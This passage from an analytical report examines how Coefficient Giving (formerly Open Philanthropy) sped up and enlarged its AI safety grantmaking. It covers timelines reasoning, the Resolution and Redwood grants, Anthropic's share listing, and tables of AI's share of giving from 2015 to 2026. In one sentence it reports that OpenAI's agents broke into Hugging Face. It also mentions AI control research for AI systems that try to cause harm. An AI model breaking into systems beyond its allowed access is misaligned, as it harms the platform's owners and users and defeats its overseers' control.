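The result changes if spending quickly makes grants worse. If rushed grants do 30% less good, spending now is better only when the chance of new money is at least roughly 50%. The argument for spending now is also weaker if the supply of good projects grows as fast as the money. Neither calculation includes the chance that transformative AI arrives before the saved money is spent, which is another reason to spend sooner.

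This reasoning applies to causes that have little to do with AI timelines. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving would support its recommendations with $1 billion, more than twice what GiveWell had committed from all its donors in 2025. The earlier plan for 2026 was $175 million. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds for smaller donors, quoted Coefficient Giving's explanation that this was a "one-off surge", driven mainly by expectations of future giving from Good Ventures and others.

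Expected donations were therefore enough to justify raising the budget for GiveWell's charities almost sixfold, even without short timelines. So short timelines probably don't explain all of the growth in AI grants, which roughly tripled. But GiveWell's charities can absorb large sums more easily than AI safety groups can, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the growth in AI grants came from expected donations and how much from short timelines.

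There is also a case for saving some of the money. MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026) discusses why paying for AI labour could be valuable during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves itself. If AI systems can soon do a year of a researcher's work for a few dollars, a funder that has already spent everything will be unable to buy that work. Cotra had considered a similar possibility in 2022.

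### Faster decisions and larger grants

Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and gave more authority over decisions to the staff who knew most about each grant. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Staff took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. By contrast, Dewey spent about 100 hours on his 2016 review of MIRI.

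Grants also became much larger. Most of the organisation's grants of over $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest for AI safety was $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit, which exceeded the combined total of all AI grants identified before 2020. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, leads Resolution with researchers from the institute and from Timaeus, an alignment research group (Resolution). Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dated the announcement to July, a month after Resolution began.

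Resolution wants AI systems to do part of the theoretical work of making advanced AI safe. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, leading models had only recently become good enough to make real progress on such theory. AI progress therefore made the grant more practical as well as more urgent. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, but $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. This condition protects the funder if Resolution can't grow as planned, though it isn't tied to the quality of the research.

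Redwood Research was a less risky choice in one respect, because grantmakers could judge it by its earlier work. It helped develop AI control, a set of methods for using AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm. Smith reported that Coefficient Giving granted it $36 million in November 2025. Oehlsen later announced that her staff had recommended more than $70 million over the next two years. By then, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

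### A team for short timelines

Zabel's Short Timelines Special Projects team is the clearest organisational response to the possibility that transformative AI is near. Berger traced it to his wish in early 2025 for the organisation to be able to react quickly if timelines proved short. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, the team researches, finds and carries out projects that she thinks would be especially helpful in that case. It looks for work that other teams neglect (Coefficient Giving). For example, Zabel's team might have reason to fund a project that has to work within two years, even if the technical team would prefer research with a larger payoff in ten years.

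The changes at Coefficient Giving go well beyond one small special team, but the other teams still plan for a range of timelines. Oehlsen thought most of the AI work was worth doing even if timelines were long.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* tries to fix the shortage of organisations. It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and argues that AI needs similar institutions and people to found them. To find founders, Coefficient Giving launched a talent scouts programme, offered a reward for successful referrals and planned pitch days with partners. Applications were still open in November, according to Coefficient Giving.

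Muehlhauser said that as timelines shortened, his team put more effort into this active search for founders, who were needed for projects that nobody had proposed in a good application, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies. A funder that expects to have only a few years has more reason to go looking than one that expects to have 20 and can wait for someone to suggest the idea.

This approach can also miss good ideas that the funder didn't think of. When EA Funds announced its Transformative AI Fund, it argued for keeping applications open to anyone. It said that organisations were the scarce resource and that most of them begin with small grants. The fund started with about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000. Coefficient Giving still has several open calls, but it closed its governance call to free up staff, which left one fewer route for unexpected proposals.

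### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Most of the expected money had therefore not arrived by the end of 2026, and Coefficient Giving's faster spending depended mainly on Good Ventures spending before that money came.

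Anthropic had already announced a public benefit fund that would receive 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation Pollard reported. It's unclear how much of this will help independent safety groups. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reported that Anthropic would keep much of its safety research inside the company and had named AI's effects on jobs as one possible focus of the fund. Employees' own donations may matter more. A programme for early staff added three dollars for every dollar they gave, and about half of the company's employees take part in donation matching.

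Nobody knows how much of this money Coefficient Giving will influence. Berger expected "well under 50 percent" of the new donors' giving to follow the advice of organisations like his. Coefficient Giving has nevertheless prepared to do more advising by hiring Joe Huston to lead that work with major philanthropists.

The new donations could also arrive slowly. Reich told Berger that wealthy people have usually given away 1–1.5% a year, far below Ransohoff's 10%. At 1.5%, the $400 billion would produce $6 billion a year instead of $40 billion. Many new donors will probably use donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for passing the money to charities. Reich added that people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a strong reason to give sooner.

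### Whether this is too fast

Coefficient Giving has a good argument that moving slowly is also risky. Berger already regretted how slow its technical spending was in 2024. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant leaving millions of dollars unspent for another year. If the danger is only a few years away, making a mediocre grant in time may be better than waiting too long to make an excellent one.

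The drawback of faster spending is weaker vetting. Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million, which is about $400,000 per working day. Berger's letter included plans for about 70 new staff across the organisation in 2026, but Muehlhauser said he often hired fewer people than planned. New staff also need managers, so hiring quickly takes up the time of the people best able to check large grants.

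A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that staff time was the problem. He named five established organisations that he thought could use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't just fund them. He had helped another funder, SFF, choose such grants within a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other donors, some could use more but not well enough to meet the funding bar, and others are waiting for staff to assess them. Only the last group supports Muehlhauser's claim about staff, since more grantmakers would make little difference to the first two.

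Another commenter thought the organisation's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight and wanted a public account of what went wrong. Staff had justified the grant's size partly by the chance that transformative AI would come early. A short timeline can make a large grant seem urgent even if it doesn't make the grant more likely to do good.

Rapid growth also leaves safety groups more dependent on one funder. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, though Resolution hopes to raise money elsewhere later. Grantees learned from the market fall and the collapse of FTX in 2022 how quickly promised money can disappear. New donors would reduce this dependence, but many of them will owe their wealth to AI companies.

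Stan (2026) argued in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI was coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. A fall in their share prices could leave safety groups short of money while the technology remained just as dangerous. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic also raises a possible conflict of interest, though a spokesperson said he and Tuna had moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

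Timelines could also lengthen again. Some of the new institutions would still be useful, and grants lasting two or three years give the funder a chance to stop. But if AI progress slowed sharply, shares in AI companies would probably fall too, and the expected donors might have much less to give. Both of Coefficient Giving's main reasons for spending quickly would then weaken at a time when it had many more organisations to support.

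## 2015–2026: AI's share of spending

Open Philanthropy made one AI grant in 2015, worth $1.2 million, and Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI work in 2026. The organization's other giving grew too, so a larger AI budget doesn't by itself show that AI became a higher priority. AI's share of all giving is a better measure, but no single source covers the whole period, and the available figures measure different things.

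The early figures come from Karnofsky's annual reviews. *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reported the 2015 grant, and *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* put AI grants at about $11 million. The AI figure for 2023 is an outside count of the grants database, from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and the total for that year comes from Longterm Wiki's summary of the annual review. The official figures for 2024 to 2026 cover technical AI safety, security and field-building.

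| Year | AI | Other longtermist grants | Total giving | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | – | under $20 million, without GiveWell's charities | over 6% | Karnofsky |
| 2016 | about $11 million | about $29 million | over $150 million | about 7% | Karnofsky |
| 2017 | about $40 million | about $32 million | over $230 million | about 17% | Open Philanthropy |
| 2018 | – | – | over $170 million | – | Karnofsky |
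| 2019 | – | – | over $200 million | – | Karnofsky |
| 2020 | – | – | over $200 million | – | Annual review |
| 2021 | – | – | over $400 million | – | Annual review |
| 2022 | – | – | over $650 million | – | Coefficient Giving |
| 2023 | $46 million | – | over $750 million | about 6% | *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*; Longterm Wiki |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million (biosecurity only) | roughly $670 million | about 25% | Coefficient Giving |
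| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million (biosecurity only) | over $1 billion | about 35% | Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September (biosecurity only) | – | – | Coefficient Giving |

The 2017 total is the sum of the amounts listed for each cause. The 2024 total is an estimate based on the March 2026 letter, in which Coefficient Giving reported that giving rose by over 50% to more than $1 billion in 2025. For 2016 and 2017, the other longtermist grants include those for biosecurity, effective altruism, and climate and nuclear risks.

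### Filling part of the gap

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (Grilo, 2022), an outside analysis, fitted a straight line to the yearly amounts in the database from 2015 to 2021. The line can be used to estimate AI grants between 2018 and 2021. It rose by $9.34 million a year in 2020 prices and reached $105 million in 2025, after allowing for inflation of 1.75% a year.

Without that inflation, the 2025 figure is about $96 million. In 2018, the middle year of the data, the line is at 96 − 7 × 9.34, or about $31 million. A line fitted in the standard way passes through the average of its data, so AI grants averaged about $31 million a year, or about $216 million in total from 2015 to 2021. Roughly $55 million of this came in the first three years, which leaves about $160 million for 2018 to 2021. That is about 16% of the $970 million or more that Open Philanthropy recommended in those four years.

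By a rougher estimate, AI's share of spending in 2022 was at most about 17%, the same as in 2017. By about May 2024, Open Philanthropy said it had given more than $370 million through its AI programme. Subtracting $216 million for the years to 2021 and $46 million for 2023 leaves roughly $110 million for 2022 and early 2024 together. AI's share would have reached 17% only if Open Philanthropy had given all of that money in 2022.

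### Why the figures don't fit together

The largest inconsistency is in 2024. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counted $63.6 million from the database, while the official figure is $168 million. Combining that paper's count for 2023 with the official figure for 2024 would make AI grants appear to nearly quadruple in a year, whereas the paper's own counts show a 38% rise.

Much of the gap probably comes from how staff labelled grants. In May 2020 Good Ventures listed $1,586,224 for the Future of Humanity Institute's research scholars under global catastrophic risks, with no AI label, although the institute did a good deal of work on AI. The $4.1 million grant to Epoch has the same general label in one listing, though Open Philanthropy described it as part of the AI focus area. Staff filed a $5,000 grant for a review of AI safety research under capacity building, according to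 Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*. Searching only for AI labels misses grants like these, which matters most for field-building.

The labels also changed over time and between versions of the database. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* points out that in 2022 the downloadable file had only three grants labelled "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", while the website had 107. The AI programme has since become the Navigating Transformative AI fund. Outside analysts have to decide how to combine these categories. One early tally, *Historical EA funding data*, sorted 25 focus areas into broader causes by judgement, and about 20% of the money went under "other".

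Other grants reach the database late or never. A commenter on a later tally, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), estimated that it might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. The tally was then revised to include unpublished grants for 2024 and 2025, which made its figures for those years more complete but no longer comparable with earlier ones.

The database lacks data on donors other than Good Ventures. This was a small problem in 2019, when Karnofsky announced that Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, would provide about $5 million a year for longtermist grants. The gap mattered more by 2025, when other donors supplied more than $200 million, about a fifth of the total.

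It is unclear whether the official AI figures include policy grants. Coefficient Giving's announcement does not list policy when it describes what the figures cover, but it mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington and gives Epoch, which the governance team helps fund, as an example of the AI work that is growing. If the figures leave out policy, AI's share is higher than the table shows. For example, another $50 million of policy grants in 2025 would raise it from 35% to 40%, if the $1 billion total already includes them.

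Annual figures usually count a whole commitment in the year the funder makes it. In September 2025 FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, received $28,675,000 for three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. That is less than $10 million a year. The recent awards to Redwood Research and Epoch total $138 million in new commitments, or about $58 million a year. If Coefficient Giving makes many such grants in 2026, commitments could fall in 2027 while its grantees continue to spend more.

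### How CSET distorts the trend

Large grants make up much of Open Philanthropy's AI spending, so a single one can substantially change a year's total. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant at $1.67 million and the median at about $257,000.

The clearest case is the $55 million grant to CSET at Georgetown, which Karnofsky counted in the review of 2018 but the database dates to January 2019. Without it, AI grants from 2018 to 2021 averaged about $26 million a year. If the other grants had been equal each year, the annual totals would depend heavily on which year included the CSET grant.

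| Where the $55 million goes | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year of the annual review | $81 million | $26 million | $26 million | $26 million |
| The award date in the database | $26 million | $81 million | $26 million | $26 million |
| Equally over five years from 2019 | $26 million | $37 million | $37 million | $37 million |

In the second version, AI spending falls by two thirds in 2020, the year the first timeline reports appeared. A reader who saw only that series might conclude that the reports reduced Open Philanthropy's interest in AI.

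The same grant probably also affects Berger's figure of more than sevenfold growth in grants to reduce catastrophic risks between 2019 and 2022. If the 2019 figure had included CSET's $55 million, the 2022 figure would have been at least $385 million. But Open Philanthropy recommended a little over $650 million in 2022 and gave $350 million of that to GiveWell's charities, which left about $300 million for everything else. Berger's 2019 figure must therefore have excluded CSET and been no higher than about $43 million. With CSET included, the growth would be about threefold at most, which is close to the growth in Open Philanthropy's total giving over the same years.

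### When AI's share rose

AI received less money than several other causes in 2016, the year it became a major priority. Karnofsky reported about $21 million for biosecurity, $20 million for criminal justice reform and $15 million for farm animal welfare, compared with $11 million for AI. Open Philanthropy's main commitment to AI that year was staff time, so the leadership considered AI more important than its share of the money suggests.

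AI's share of total giving then more than doubled in 2017, mostly because of the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, the share would have been about 5%, lower than in 2016. By the estimates above, it stayed at about 16% from 2018 to 2021 and was no more than about 17% in 2022. Both AI grants and the rest of the budget grew in these years.

Most of the jump in the table from 6% in 2023 to 25% in 2024 comes from the switch to official figures. The outside count for 2024 gives a share of about 9%. The increase in 2025 is much more reliable, because the figures for both years are official and have the same scope. Technical safety grants alone rose from about 7% of total giving to about 16%, and accounted for $111 million of the $183 million increase in AI spending. The rest of AI spending, which includes security and field-building, rose more slowly, from $122 million to $194 million.

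AI's share may not rise as much in 2026 as its budget. If all of the $1 billion for GiveWell's charities counts towards that year, $1 billion for AI would be less than half of the total, which also includes farm animal welfare and other causes.

The comparison with biosecurity gives a different picture.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11 million | $21 million | 34% |
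| 2017 | $40 million | $15 million | 73% |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 85% |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 84% |

In 2025, spending on AI and spending on biosecurity both slightly more than doubled, so AI's share hardly moved. It may not change much in 2026 either. If biosecurity grants continue at the pace of the first nine months, they will reach about $200 million, which would put AI's share at roughly 83%. AI gained its large lead over biosecurity sometime between 2016 and 2024, but the available figures don't show when. The OpenAI grant again distorts the 2017 figure. Without it, AI's share that year would have been 40%.

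The 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* found that over roughly five years, Open Philanthropy's AI grants had increased while its other spending on catastrophic risks had stayed about the same. Its author concluded that the extra AI money had either been added to that spending or come at the expense of causes such as global health. One commenter found this hard to believe because several well-known groups that study other catastrophic risks had shrunk.

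### Whether spending changed after the reports

If the reports had a large and quick effect on the budget, AI grants should have risen faster after 2020 or 2021.

| Published | Research | Spending in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Carlsmith on the brain, Cotra's biological anchors | Total giving roughly doubled in 2021, but support for GiveWell's charities rose by $200 million, about the same amount. |
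| 2021 | Davidson's priors and growth report, Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, the "most important century" series | AI grants were probably no more than about $110 million in 2022, out of over $650 million. |
| 2022 | Cotra's shorter timeline | The outside count for 2023 is $46 million. |
| Early 2023 | Davidson's takeoff report | The outside count for 2024 is $63.6 million. |

The counts for 2023 and 2024 are below the earlier trend. Grilo's trend line gives about $82 million for 2023 and $93 million for 2024. Part of the shortfall may come from unpublished grants or a narrower definition of AI safety. The pause in new longtermist commitments at the end of 2022 may also have delayed some grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $157 million to technical safety alone, far above the $105 million on Grilo's line.

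These figures can't rule out a moderate effect, because AI grants varied so much from year to year. From 2015 to 2021 they typically differed from Grilo's trend line by about $26 million, nearly as much as the average year's spending. If a report had led Open Philanthropy to give an extra $10 million a year, the increase would not be visible in these figures. The upward trend is also uncertain, since Grilo's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million.

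The clearest increase in AI's share of spending came in 2025, about five years after Cotra's first report and two years after Davidson's takeoff report. The reports may have contributed after a long delay, but by then AI systems had improved greatly and the organisation had new leaders, which makes it harder to tell whether the reports caused the increase.

### Other explanations for the timing

Open Philanthropy deliberately kept its giving fairly level before the reports appeared. Karnofsky wrote that it could fairly easily have increased its grants in 2016, but he first wanted to think more about how to compare worldviews. In the 2018 review, he still considered this work necessary before giving much more. The worldview investigations were part of that work, so they may have helped the leadership feel ready to expand. This is the best argument that the growth after 2020 depended on this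 research. However, the first large increase went to GiveWell's charities, and Open Philanthropy based it on research into global health and on the rise in Moskovitz's wealth.

Annual grants can also fail to show a decision in favour of AI. In 2018, Open Philanthropy chose to hold money in reserve, partly for later longtermist work, which had fewer projects ready for funding than near-term causes did. A funder that became more worried about AI could have responded by saving even more, which would not have changed AI's share of current spending.

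A shortage of staff and good projects could have delayed any response to the reports. It would also explain why technical safety grants grew so quickly in 2025, after the team issued a large call for proposals and sped up its approval process.

Public progress in AI fits the recent growth in spending better than the reports do, but it didn't have an immediate effect either. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and the outside count for 2023 was still only $46 million. If spending didn't visibly jump within a year of ChatGPT's release, the lack of a jump after a technical report is weak evidence that staff ignored the report.

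Biosecurity is a rough comparison, because none of the reports was mainly about pandemics. Its grants more than doubled in 2025 and had more than doubled again by September 2026. This suggests that much of the two programmes' recent growth had shared causes, such as more money and faster approval. Beliefs about AI may still have contributed, because AI that could help design biological weapons would make biosecurity more urgent too.
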